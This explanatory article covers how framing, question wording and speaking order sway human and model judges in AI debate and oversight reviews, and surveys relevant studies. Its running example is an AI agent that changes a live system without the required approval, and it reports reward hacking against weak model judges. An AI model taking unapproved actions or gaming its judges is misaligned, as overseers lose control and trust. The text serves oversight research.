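# How the first argument's framing steers human and AI judges

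## How a frame enters an adjudication

In AI debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge, either a person or another model, decides which of them won. Debate is one of a group of methods called scalable oversight, which try to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot check directly. For example, someone who couldn't write a long proof may still be able to tell which of two experts arguing about it has found a flaw. The verdict can be used as a grade in an evaluation or as the reward that trains the next version of the system.

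Every dispute put to a judge needs a *frame*, an account of which question decides it, which facts count and who must prove what. A judge may adopt the frame of whoever speaks first or writes the question, and then use it to weigh all later evidence.

### Debate, consultancy, critique and model judges

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the original game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, asked where to go on vacation, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knew none of this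 beforehand, and learns it because each agent gains by exposing what the other left out.

The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. In their small first test, two programs each named the digit in a handwritten image, one of them falsely, and took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by debaters who had to commit to their answers in advance.

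They also give a theoretical argument in which *q* is the question, an input that neither debater chooses, *x* is Alice's statement, and *y* is Bob's reply. The judge, *H*, returns 1 if Alice has won. Alice can win a two-step debate if there is some *x* such that *H(q, x, y)* = 1 for every *y*. With enough additional rounds of alternating statements, a judge capable only of quick checks could in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

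Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) established consultancy as a baseline. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on questions about stories that the judge could not read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges reached 76%, 54% and 48% respectively.

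In critique, a simpler arrangement than debate, a critic reads a finished answer and either endorses it or says what is wrong with it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of debater and judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Debate helped in three of them, and in those three, one independent critique recovered most of the benefit of a full debate.

Much of this work uses a *model judge*, a language model that scores outputs or picks a winner, because human labels are slow and expensive. But a system in training learns what its judge mistakenly rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems under a weaker model judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept climbing while its answers got worse. When a critic was trained alongside the model, the judge stayed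 reliable for much longer, although the researchers had to cap the length of critiques because an uncapped critic won almost every exchange by exploiting the judge's bias toward long texts. Human judges may gain more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, with mixed results for model judges.

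In all of these experiments, the question itself was beyond dispute. A final answer in mathematics is right or wrong no matter who describes the problem. The results therefore bear on whether debate exposes false answers, but are little help in judging cases where the parties disagree over what to ask. In those cases, the premise about lies gives less protection than it seems to, because a frame can win a debate without containing any false statement for an opponent to refute.

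### One change to a live system, two questions

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to stop its checkout page from timing out, and the agent changes a setting on the live system without asking anyone. A reviewer must decide whether the agent acted acceptably. The two sides agree on all the facts but frame the question differently. One asks whether the agent exceeded its permissions, and the other asks whether it did what the user wanted without causing harm.

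| Undisputed fact | Under "did it exceed its permissions?" | Under "did it do what the user wanted without harm?" |
|---|---|---|
| Its instructions required a person's approval for production changes | The rule that decides the case | Background |
| It asked nobody | The breach | Matters only if asking would have prevented some harm |
| The timeouts stopped | Beside the point | The user got what they asked for |
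| Nothing else broke, and one command undoes the change | Mitigation at best | Removes the main objection |
| It listed the change in its report | Not a substitute for approval | A sign of good faith |
| **Natural verdict** | **Unacceptable** | **Acceptable** |

The frame also shifts the burden of proof. If the issue is permissions, the defending side must show that there was an approval, and if the issue is the outcome, the accusing side must show that harm occurred. There was no approval and no harm, so whichever side carries the burden loses.

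*Framing capture* occurs when a verdict depends on whose frame the judge adopted, beyond what the evidence or the merits of that frame justify. Suppose the same judge could hear the same case about an agent's action in either order. If the accusing side speaks first, the judge looks for evidence that the action was approved, and the agent loses. The agent wins if the defending side speaks first, because the judge looks for evidence of damage instead.

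This is close to what *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) calls the framing effect, in which a model's responses change with a question's framing while the evidence, and the fact it determines, stay the same. The benchmark's correct answers are known, so a judge swayed by the framing makes a visible mistake. In the production case, however, the two questions have different correct answers. A judge that adopts the framing can correctly answer the question as framed, so an auditor who checks only the reasoning from question to verdict will find nothing wrong.

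### Five points of entry

**The question's author** frames the dispute first, before anyone has argued. A review form headed "Did the agent exceed its permissions?" has already largely set the frame. Debaters in the game of Irving and colleagues may argue that a question is too hard to answer, and the judge can reward them for it, but the rules give them no way to replace the question. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) describes a protocol that comes closer to allowing this. A critic can attack a test question as ill-posed, and if the attack succeeds, the organisers drop everything that involved the question. That would not help here, because "Did it exceed its permissions?" is a clear question, and the complaint is that the company needed the answer to a different one. When the judge is a model, the author's influence extends to the whole prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026)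 treats the model and its prompt together as "the judge", after two prompts with the same meaning produced different majority verdicts on several items.

The *opener* argues first, and the *respondent* answers. In a *sequential debate*, the respondent sees the opener's speech in each round before writing its own. In a *simultaneous debate*, as in the experiments of Khan and colleagues and of Carro and colleagues, neither side sees the other's speech for a round until it has written its own. This prevents the opener from setting the terms of the respondent's first speech, though the judge still has to read one speech before the other. Formats built around a critic always have an opener, because the proposer must answer before the critic has anything to criticise. An agent defending its own production change would write first, and could begin by describing the customers whose checkout it repaired.

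In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) draw on legal research to warn that an early hypothesis or framing may dominate a case even when later evidence should change the assessment. Their own experiment does not test this. Each side in their detective-story debates opened by stressing the facts that favoured it, but the researchers kept these openings the same across conditions and varied the later speeches.

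**A respondent who accepts the opener's terms** reinforces the frame. If the opener says the issue is permissions, the defending side might reply that the agent's credentials technically allowed it to write to the production system. That reply may be true and may even win, but the judge has then heard both sides treat permissions as the issue and has no prompt to consider anything else. Debate encourages respondents to do this. Irving and colleagues expect good play to follow a single line of argument, and they hold that an agent who switches should lose: if Alice drops Alaska for Hawaii once Bob has proposed Bali, Bob wins. They had changes of answer in mind, but a respondent who argues about credentials for two rounds and then protests that permissions were never the point looks much like Alice proposing Hawaii. A judge applying the rule could well punish that respondent, so an objection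 to the frame is probably safest in the first reply.

**Earlier scores and critiques** pass on a frame as well as a conclusion. A first reviewer who writes "unapproved production change, severity high" gives the next judge both a rating and a description of the case. How much harm this does depends on whether the next judge checks what it reads. Elasky and colleagues found that in the two pairings where debate gave no benefit, judges did far less checking once a critic's speech appeared in the transcript, and summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of verifying it. The study used code and logic puzzles, and varied whether a critic was present but not how the case was framed. Still, a judge that does not check a critic's claims is unlikely to question the critic's choice of issue.

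**The judge's own written reasons** are the last way in. A judge that reads the file with permissions in mind will note the missing approval, may leave out the repaired checkout, and will then decide from its notes. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) tested an extreme form of this, in which a model judge wrote an evidence record and a separate call reached the verdict from that record alone. Agreement with human preferences fell, and the verdicts depended more on the order of the answers. (The procedure changed several things at once, so the cause is uncertain. Asking for the evidence and the verdict in a single call did not do the same damage.)

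Fuller notes alone do not solve the problem. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), model judges listed the evidence for and against a claim and then ruled. When they gave a one-sided verdict on a claim with conflicting evidence, their list usually included evidence against that verdict, though less often for two open-weight judges (27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37). Neither experiment manipulated a frame, but together they suggest that notes can omit facts a frame makes seem irrelevant, and that a judge can also write those facts down and then ignore them.

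### Four effects that resemble capture

An *anchor* is a value or verdict seen earlier that pulls a later judgment towards itself. For example, a judge shown an earlier severity rating of 8 out of 10 for the production change answers 7, while a judge shown a 3 answers 4, even though the question on the form is the same. Liu and colleagues use a wider definition, in which any information that comes first can be an anchor, including an opening frame. The narrow definition is more useful to a designer because they can hide a number from the judge but have to give it some question.

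A *speaking-order effect* is a change in the verdict caused by which side argues first or last. Suppose both sides accept permissions as the issue and disagree only about whether an approval from last month covered the change. If the judge finds for whichever side spoke last, the cause cannot be a difference in frames. Speaking order can favour either the first or the last speaker. Liu and colleagues found human judges more accurate when the correct side spoke first, while Carro and colleagues avoided sequential debate because of earlier evidence that it favours the second speaker.

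*Position bias* can occur without a debate. Suppose a judge compares two finished reports on the incident, labelled A and B, then compares them again with the labels and order swapped and the text unchanged. A judge that picks A both times is favouring a label or position, regardless of which report has it. Khan and colleagues guarded against this by running every judgment twice, once with the debaters in reversed order.

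Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with or flattery of the user, is harder to separate from framing. In the plain case, a user adds to the form that they were delighted with the agent and hope the reviewer agrees. If deleting that sentence flips the verdict, the judge was pleasing the user. Kim and colleagues draw the same line, attributing the framing effect to a model that reasons from a false presupposition in the question, without social pressure. Yet *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counts uncritical acceptance of a user's framing as a form of sycophancy, and the two do overlap when the delighted user also wrote the question. One can tell them apart by submitting the same question on an anonymous form. If the verdict stays the same, the judge is following the frame.

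### When the first frame is the right one

Sometimes the side that argues first has correctly identified the issue. Suppose the company decided, before it deployed any agents, that incident reviews are for establishing whether an agent stayed within its permissions, since an unapproved change that does no harm today may take the whole shop offline next month. If the accusing side opens by saying so, the judge is right to adopt that frame and give little weight to the good outcome, rather than treat it as equally important.

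Philosophers have defended responding to frames on more general grounds. Bermúdez (2022), in *Rational framing effects*, argues that a frame can work reflectively, by making aspects of a situation salient. Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, argues that a frame may be implicit testimony, in which case a rational agent should respond to it. Levy's account fits an on-call engineer with no stake in the result who files the incident under "permissions", because the judge can learn something about how the system works from the engineer's choice. It fits a debater much less well, because a debater would choose the convenient frame whatever the truth was.

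An auditor therefore cannot identify capture just by detecting that a judge accepted a frame. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) took the automatic scorer that Cheng and colleagues had built to flag replies that accept a user's framing, and ran it on several styles of reply. The scorer flagged between 70% and 96% of the replies in every style, including 96% of both outright flattery and correct replies that worked within the user's frame. Pulipaka and colleagues propose also asking whether accepting the frame was warranted.

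In the production case, this means checking a source that neither side controls, such as the written review policy or the user's original instructions, to find out what the reviewer was there to decide. If the reviewer was there to judge permissions, adopting the accusing side's frame was justified. If the reviewer was there to judge outcomes, the same verdict on the same reasoning is a mistake, and the influence of whoever spoke first is a likely explanation. If the source doesn't specify, both frames may be defensible, and the judge should give a reason for its choice that would hold whichever side had spoken first.

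It also helps to know what verdict the same judge reaches when the other side's frame comes first, especially where the policy doesn't address the question. Gardiner's *The Commutativity of Evidence* discusses the principle that the order in which someone acquires evidence should not affect what it is reasonable for them to believe. A judge who has heard both frames has the same material in either order, so if the verdict still favors whichever frame came first, the judge gave that frame weight for being first.

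The policy is still needed alongside the rerun. A judge might correctly convict the agent under a permissions policy but acquit it when the defending side opens, in which case the original verdict was right by luck. Another judge might ask about permissions in every case, including those where the policy requires judging by outcomes. That judge would pass the rerun and still be wrong in those cases, even though no debater had steered it.

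A single rerun is also not enough, because model judges' verdicts also vary at random. The *flip rate* is how often the verdict changes when only the wording, order or frame changes. *Self-agreement* is how often a judge repeats its verdict on identical input, and *JudgeSense* (2026) scores the effect of rewording against that baseline. If a judge repeats its verdict 90% of the time, a flip rate of 12% after a change of frame is hardly more than noise, but 40% would be a serious finding.

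A *polarity pair* is a narrower check made up of two questions about the same item, one asking whether a property holds and the other whether it is absent, such as "did the agent stay within its permissions?" and "did the agent go outside its permissions?" A consistent judge answers yes to one and no to the other. But both questions are about permissions, so a judge can pass this check every time without considering whether the user got what they wanted.

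## Wording the question put to a model judge

The wording of a question can change while the issue stays the same. A polarity pair makes about the smallest such change, keeping the evidence and the property being judged the same and switching only the meaning of "yes". In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave polarity pairs to 14 model judges, and all 14 contradicted themselves on some pairs.

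### Opposite questions, same answer

The judges were four OpenAI models, four from Meta's Llama family and six from Alibaba's Qwen family. They judged whether an answer was truthful (1,000 items), whether a reply gave concrete help towards a prohibited goal (300), whether a text was toxic (1,000) and whether a sentence was grammatical (1,000). Each prompt included instructions to think step by step, write a one-sentence rationale and finish with yes or no.

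A judge contradicts itself if it answers yes to both questions in a pair or no to both. If *p₁₁* is the share of pairs with two yeses and *p₀₀* is the share with two noes, the judge's inconsistency is *p₁₁ + p₀₀*. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree, is the share of "yes" among all the judge's answers minus one half, because a consistent judge says yes exactly once per pair. This equals *(p₁₁ − p₀₀)/2*, so a judge with equal shares of double yeses and double noes can be very inconsistent and show no acquiescence.

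| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average inconsistency (%) | Lean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.10 | 6.67 | 3.20 | 6.80 | 5.69 | −0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.60 | 10.67 | 2.10 | 4.70 | 5.77 | −1.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.50 | 5.46 | 3.20 | 7.40 | 7.89 | +2.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.80 | 12.67 | 70.90 | 4.30 | 26.42 | −3.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.36 | 80.08 | 34.18 | 91.55 | 66.29 | +0.19 |

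Llama 3.2 1B did worse than chance, since two coin flips match half the time. Larger models mostly did better, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model contradicted itself on 70.90% of the toxicity pairs, compared with 5.70% for the 7-billion-parameter version. A designer therefore has to test their chosen judge on the task it will be used for.

The Llama models leaned towards agreeing and the GPT models towards rejecting. The leans look negligible because the formula spreads them over all the answers, including the consistent ones. The formula implies that in almost four fifths of its contradictions, Llama 3.3 70B said yes to both opposing questions, while GPT-5 said no to both in almost four fifths of its own. If GPT-5 leaned the same way when judging the production change, asking "did the agent exceed its permissions?" would favour the agent in a borderline case, and asking "did the agent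 stay within its permissions?" would count against it.

Some of this inconsistency is ordinary run-to-run noise. A score like JudgeSense's would subtract it, but Hwang and colleagues did not. They measured it only for GPT-5-mini, where three runs on identical prompts disagreed 0.8% of the time, compared with 5.69% for the polarity pairs, so noise explains little of that judge's result. The other 13 judges have no such baseline. The main results come from one run each, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it.

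GPT-5's worst task was jailbreak detection. In one case, a user had asked for a video game glorifying violence against civilians. Asked whether the reply gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 said yes, citing the missions, weapons and protagonist that the reply described. Asked whether the same reply avoided concrete guidance, it said yes again, on the ground that the description was generic. Either rationale is plausible by itself, so an auditor who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it. (The wording may share the blame. The other tasks negate an adjective, as in "toxic" and "non-toxic", while this one sets "provide" against "avoid", and a reply with a little guidance in it sits awkwardly between the two.)

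A polarity pair can show that a model's answers contradict each other, but not why. A model might answer "yes" because that is its verdict, because it favors the word itself, or because of whether "yes" is listed first or second. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these factors in 1.35 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The trials used twenty moral dilemmas, so the models were giving their own views, not grading anyone's work.

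The basic arithmetic carries over easily. Suppose a judge finds the production change acceptable in 80% of runs when that answer is "yes" and in 40% when it is "no". The average, 60%, estimates the judge's support for "acceptable", and the 40-point gap measures the effect of the answer format. Huang then varied the printed order of the options, which splits the gap into parts due to position and to the word itself, and repeated the test with neutral labels such as A and B.

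Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had a gap of −0.91, where 1 is the largest possible pull. This combined a pull of −0.70 towards the word "no" with a pull of −0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a gap of only −0.08, but under neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards whichever option affirmed the question. Presumably an opposite pull away from the word "yes" had offset this in yes/no form. A judge that passes a polarity check in yes/no form may therefore fail when the designer switches to lettered options.

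More reasoning didn't reliably help. It reduced the largest pulls towards words and positions. It also cut Luna's pull towards affirming from 0.42 to 0.22, but Luna's yes/no gap hardly changed, so measuring only that gap would have missed the drop.

Huang also found that these effects are strongest when a model is close to undecided and disappear when it clearly favors one answer, so almost any judge will look robust on a set of easy cases. The wording is likely to matter in cases like the production change, which broke a rule but repaired the checkout.

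### Slanted questions and slanted premises

Both questions in a polarity pair are fair, but in practice a question often suggests its own answer. Kim and colleagues built FramingQA to find out where in the prompt such a suggestion makes a model's answers worse. The benchmark has 756 contexts: 294 from law, 200 from finance, 100 from medicine and 162 household tasks for a simulated robot. Experts determined the correct answer for each legal, financial and medical context. Nine open models, with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, answered the text questions.

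The question can be slanted at three levels. At the root level, it names a candidate answer, as in "Is this B?" At the propositional level, it is meant to be neutral but comes with a premise that favours one candidate. At the global level, it names a candidate and gives a premise that favours it, as in "Given this reason to think B, is it B?"

Kim and colleagues report both average accuracy and *strict accuracy*, which is the share of contexts in which a model answers every variant of the question correctly. A model that answers nine out of ten variants correctly in every context has an average accuracy of 90% and a strict accuracy of zero.

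In one legal context, a customer wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks which office to name as the defendant. The task is to classify the problem. The correct category is "courts", because the customer is asking about procedure, but "consumer" is a tempting wrong answer. The four root-level questions were as follows.

| Question | Correct answer | Model's answer |
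|---|---|---|
| Is this a courts question? | Yes | Yes |
| This is not a courts question, correct? | No | Yes |
| Is this a consumer question? | No | Yes |
| This is not a consumer question, correct? | Yes | Yes |

The model has agreed that the problem is about courts and that it is not, and that it is about consumer matters and that it is not. Two of its four answers are correct, so its average accuracy is 50%. Its strict accuracy is 0%, which better reflects how reliable it is.

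On yes/no questions, the nine models averaged between 52.4% and 61.0%, but none got every variant right for any context, so their strict accuracy was zero. That score is a little harsh, because each context has more than 54 yes/no variants, a single mistake fails the whole context, and some of the marking is debatable. For example, one variant asks whether the small claim is a courts question "based on" the customer's annoyance at the closed shop. The marked answer is no, because annoyance doesn't make it one. The model said yes and rejected the negated version, which is at least consistent. On multiple-choice questions, averages ran from 48.0% to 60.3%, and strict accuracy was higher, from 1.4% to 35.2%.

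In Kim and colleagues' main result, Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.3% on multiple choice when the question named a wrong answer, and 76.6% when a premise pointed to a wrong answer but the question was supposedly neutral. With both slants it scored 39.3%, close to its score with the slanted question alone. They conclude that a premise adds almost nothing once the question itself is slanted.

The size of that contrast is doubtful. Across the nine models, accuracy was 67% to 85% with a misleading premise but only 55% to 62% on a neutral question, and a misleading premise should not improve accuracy. The published templates probably explain this, because they name the correct option in the misleading-premise condition ("Is this A, based on" a reason to think B). If the multiple-choice items followed those templates, the 76.6% partly reflects a hint, and the comparison is between questions that name the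 wrong answer and questions that name the right one.

The neutral question is a safer baseline, and Llama 3.1 8B's 34.3% is at least 20 points below the range the models scored on it. When the question named the correct answer instead, the same model scored 84.4%, so changing which option was named shifted its score by 50 points. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the difference was 6 points (67.3% against 61.0%).

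It is hard to know how far this applies beyond the models tested. FramingQA's text results include no closed models. Its models had only 8 or 16 tokens per answer, too few for reasoning, and they were answering questions rather than grading someone else's work. The judges in the polarity experiments did reason briefly, and the best of them contradicted themselves on about 6% of pairs. A current frontier model should come closer to that figure than to FramingQA's, though a polarity pair is a much easier test than a question that names the wrong answer.

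Naming both answers in the question may not fix the problem of naming only one. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, wording each question nine ways. One dispute was whether a policy covering car "accessories" pays for a navigation system damaged inside the car. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict under all nine wordings.

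Purushothama and colleagues counted how often each wording produced a verdict that differed from the same model's majority verdict. The plain question, "is he covered, yes or no?", accounted for 3% of these dissenting verdicts. A list with "covered" as option A and "not covered" as option B accounted for 14%, and the same list in reverse order for 8%. The largest share, 21%, came from "do you disagree with the statement that he is covered?" Some of the wordings are confusing for people too, and most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the strongest of them, gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Still, including both options in the prompt did not make these models consistent, and it made the order of the options another variable to control.

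Purushothama and colleagues also warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the result rewords the question until the model gives the answer they want. Courts have a similar worry when a party drafts the question.

A closing "right?" or "correct?" is best left out, since nobody can say in advance whether it will make a judge more or less likely to agree. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested such tags on 106 models and found that they raised agreement in some and lowered it in others. For GPT-4o-mini, the direction depended on whether the question named both options. A designer who assumes that a tag encourages agreement, and tries to correct for it, could easily correct in the wrong direction.

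### Who tells the story

Incident reports often come from someone involved, and the prompt may present one party as the person asking. Farzi, Dietz and Carton tested the effect of this in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, using Wikipedia discussions that ended in a personal attack. They replaced one speaker's username with "Me" and changed nothing else. They then asked four models whether the conversation ended in a personal attack, who made it, and whose behaviour was more problematic.

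When the transcript showed only usernames, the models blamed the attacker 66.7% of the time. This fell to 58.5% when the attacker was labelled "Me" and rose to 70.5% when someone else was, a range of 12 points. The range grew to 16.5 points when the researchers removed the attack from the transcript, which left the judge with weaker evidence. When the models were asked to name the attacker, the range was 6.5 points with the attack in the transcript and 8.5 points without it. When they were asked a yes/no question about whether an attack took place, the label changed the result by about a point at most.

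Like evaluative questions, factual ones can be unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on who made the attack fell from 76.2% to 52.1% when the attacker was "Me", even though the attack was there in the transcript. The question that got steady answers can be answered without picking a person, so the safest factual question asks what happened and doesn't make the judge choose between the parties. The models also varied a great deal. GPT-4.1-mini's blame for the attacker dropped only from 77.9% to 75.8%.

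Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, always showed the model both parties' full accounts of 60 disputes. They varied only the order and which account was headed "my side" and which "their side", so the effect of the first-person label could not have come from the narrator's version being more complete or more sympathetic. GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 logits higher on average when the position belonged to the user, and Qwen2.5-7B's was 16.10 higher. A logit is a unit of log-odds, and a shift of 9.34 would turn odds of 100 to 1 against a party into slightly more than 100 to 1 in their favour.

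Telling the model not to be sycophantic worked poorly. Qwen barely responded to the instruction, and GPT-4.1 overcorrected, turning against the user by 5.94 logits. Christian and Mazor got better results by relabelling the parties with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", so that the model couldn't tell which one was the user.

Both studies kept the issue fixed and put the user's identity in the prompt, which is a form of the sycophancy problem. Neither tested a report in which an AI agent describes its own actions as "I". But if the on-call engineer who supervised the agent pastes in "my account" of the incident, the prompt has the same structure as Christian and Mazor's. Neutral headings are worth using because they take no extra effort.

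### Loaded terms and premises

A label for the event can slant a question as much as a label for a person. One version of the question calls the agent's action an "unauthorised intervention" and another calls it a "checkout fix". Both phrases are partly true, but each also implies part of the verdict.

The closest evidence comes from political questions. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in their contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini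 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%.

Those results concern the models' own stances, and a judge applying a rubric to a file of evidence has more to base its answer on. The terms are also not perfect synonyms, and a contested label may imply a claim that a sensible reader would take into account. The results do show that a label can be enough to change the side a model takes, and that some current models are much less susceptible to this than others.

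Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also varied the premise. For example, one immigration question emphasized pressure on public services, and its counterpart emphasized economic growth. Changing the premise moved the open-weight models' answers by an average of 1.22 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.88 for changing the terminology. Premises had little effect in FramingQA, but here they were part of what the model had to respond to. In multiple choice, the model rated its agreement with the slanted statement itself, and in open text the question contained the assumption. The two versions were also written independently, so a model could agree with both without changing its position on policy. The two experiments are compatible if a premise mainly affects answers when the model has to accept it in order to respond.

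A model judge asked "given the agent's disregard for the approval rule, how serious was the breach?" cannot rate the severity without accepting that the agent disregarded the rule and that this was a breach.

### Redrafting the review question

Suppose the company's form for the production change reads: "The agent made an unauthorised change to the live system. It exceeded its permissions, correct?" The form presents a characterisation of the change as background, then names one answer and invites the judge to agree with it. This treats the issue as settled before the judge has read the file. A better form would separate the background from the question the judge has to decide.

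1. Which of the agent's instructions covered changes to the live system? Quote them.
2. Did a person approve this settings change before the agent made it? Answer yes, no or "the file does not show".
3. What happened to the checkout page after the change, and what else changed?
4. Which issue must this review decide? Quote the passage of the review policy that settles it, or write "not stated".
5. On that issue, was the settings change acceptable or unacceptable? If the file or the policy leaves this open, write "unresolved" and name what is missing.

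"Settings change" replaces both loaded terms, "unauthorised change" and "checkout fix". The judge therefore no longer starts out knowing that nobody approved the change, a fact that may be decisive. Question 2 asks the judge to determine this, and a careless judge may get it wrong, so someone should check a sample of these findings against the file.

**Question 5 names both verdicts.** This puts them in an order, so the question has to be run twice, with the verdicts swapped the second time. Telling the judge to ignore the order is not enough. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* (Padolsey, Collective Intelligence Project) reports that, in tests of eight models, judges comparing two responses chose the second about 61% of the time. Under one labelling scheme, telling them to avoid position bias increased this preference by more than 5 points. An alternative is to name neither verdict and ask the judge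 to state its decision in its own words.

If the question names neither side, a second model has to read the free-text answer and record the verdict. Huang found this workable. 97.5% of free-text answers committed to one side, and transcribing models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored. But the dilemmas offered two clear courses of action, and incident reviews may produce more hedging.

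In a separate call, the judge should also answer the opposite of question 2, "did the agent make this settings change without a person's approval?" This doubles the calls for that question and produces contradictions that someone must resolve. A thousand reviews would produce about 57 contradictions at GPT-5-mini's average rate, and about 107 at GPT-5's rate on jailbreak detection. A person should review those cases, because averaging the two answers would hide the judge's inconsistency. Even when the two answers are consistent, both may be wrong.

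**The findings come before the verdict.** This order lets an auditor see whether a disputed verdict comes from a disputed fact or from the standard the judge applied. The form takes longer to fill in, and verdicts could get worse if the judge relies only on its written findings, as they did in the earlier experiment where a judge ruled from its written record alone. The judge should therefore still have the whole file when it reaches question 5. The results of Farzi and colleagues also suggest that the factual questions should avoid mentioning people where possible. Question 2, for example, covers whether an approval existed, not whether the agent or the engineer was responsible for getting one.

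**The issue comes from the policy.** This change addresses framing capture most directly, but it has the least experimental support, since none of the polarity pairs, the insurance wordings or the "Me" labels changed the issue. Naming both verdicts doesn't prevent framing capture either, because both may be verdicts on permissions. Question 4 makes the judge find the issue in the policy, which neither side wrote for the case. If the policy is about permissions, question 5 will be about permissions too, as it should be. If the judge writes "not stated", a person has to choose the issue, and the company may discover that it has been running reviews without agreeing on their purpose. The "unresolved" option also has a drawback, since some judges will use it to avoid hard cases, and the designer should track how often they do.

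Once the form is in use, its wording should stay fixed, including phrases that seem merely polite. The two prompts in *The Coin Flip Judge?* differed mainly in style, with one calling the model "an impartial judge" and the other asking it to act as a fair evaluator and giving it steps to follow. A company that switches to the new form can't compare its verdicts directly with last year's until it has run a batch of old cases through both forms. A change in the acceptance rate would show how much the old verdicts depended on the wording of the question.

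## Who states the issues: evidence from courts

At Donald Trump's hush-money trial in 2024, the prosecutor told the jury, "This case is about a criminal conspiracy and fraud." Trump's lawyers replied that there was nothing wrong with trying to influence an election: "It's called democracy." A Harvard teacher of trial skills, who described the exchange in the Cyprus Mail (2024), notes that many lawyers begin with the words "This is a case about".

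Psychologists and legal scholars have studied the effects of opening statements in court. Their findings may not fully apply to AI debates, because a judge gives the jury its list of possible verdicts. A lawyer can tell jurors what the case is about but can't remove murder from that list. An AI debate may have no such list, or the debater who speaks first may supply it.

### Jurors build a story, then look for a verdict

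The best-known account of how jurors decide is the story model, which Pennington and Hastie (1987) divide into three stages in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*. Jurors first arrange the evidence into a story linked by causes and motives. They then learn the verdict categories from the judge's instructions, and finally pick the category that best fits the story. For example, a juror whose story has the defendant "pinned against a wall" must decide whether that counts as "unable to escape", which the law of self-defence may require. In this model, evidence affects the verdict through its place in the story.

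Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, explain what makes a juror accept a story. *Coverage* is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. *Coherence* combines consistency, plausibility and completeness. *Uniqueness* is the absence of a coherent rival story, and a juror who sees two coherent stories should have less confidence in either.

Some of the support comes from an experiment summarised in OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011). Participants read statements from a real trial over a killing, gave a verdict, and then took a memory test they weren't expecting. Those who voted guilty remembered more of the prosecution's story, and they also falsely remembered more statements that followed from it. Those who voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story.

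This doesn't show that the story caused the verdict, because people could choose a verdict first and then build a story to justify it. Pennington and Hastie point this out, and they ran an experiment that made each side's story easier or harder to build. They played 130 students a recorded summary of the Johnson trial, with 50 sentences of prosecution evidence followed by 50 of defence evidence. Every student heard the same sentences, but each side's came either in story order, following the events as they happened, or in witness order, following the testimony at the original trial. The students then chose between murder and not guilty.

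| Share voting guilty | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% | 78% |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% | 63% |

Presenting evidence in story order gained the prosecution 15 or 28 points and the defence 19 or 32, depending on how the other side presented its evidence. The defence always went second, so the second story clearly influenced the students. If the first coherent story had fixed the students' verdicts, a better defence story should have achieved little. Each group had only about 32 students, too few to show which side gained more.

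Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the other students, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, and it fits the theory poorly, because two good stories should have made the students less sure. The result suggests that a judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether a different presentation would have changed the verdict.

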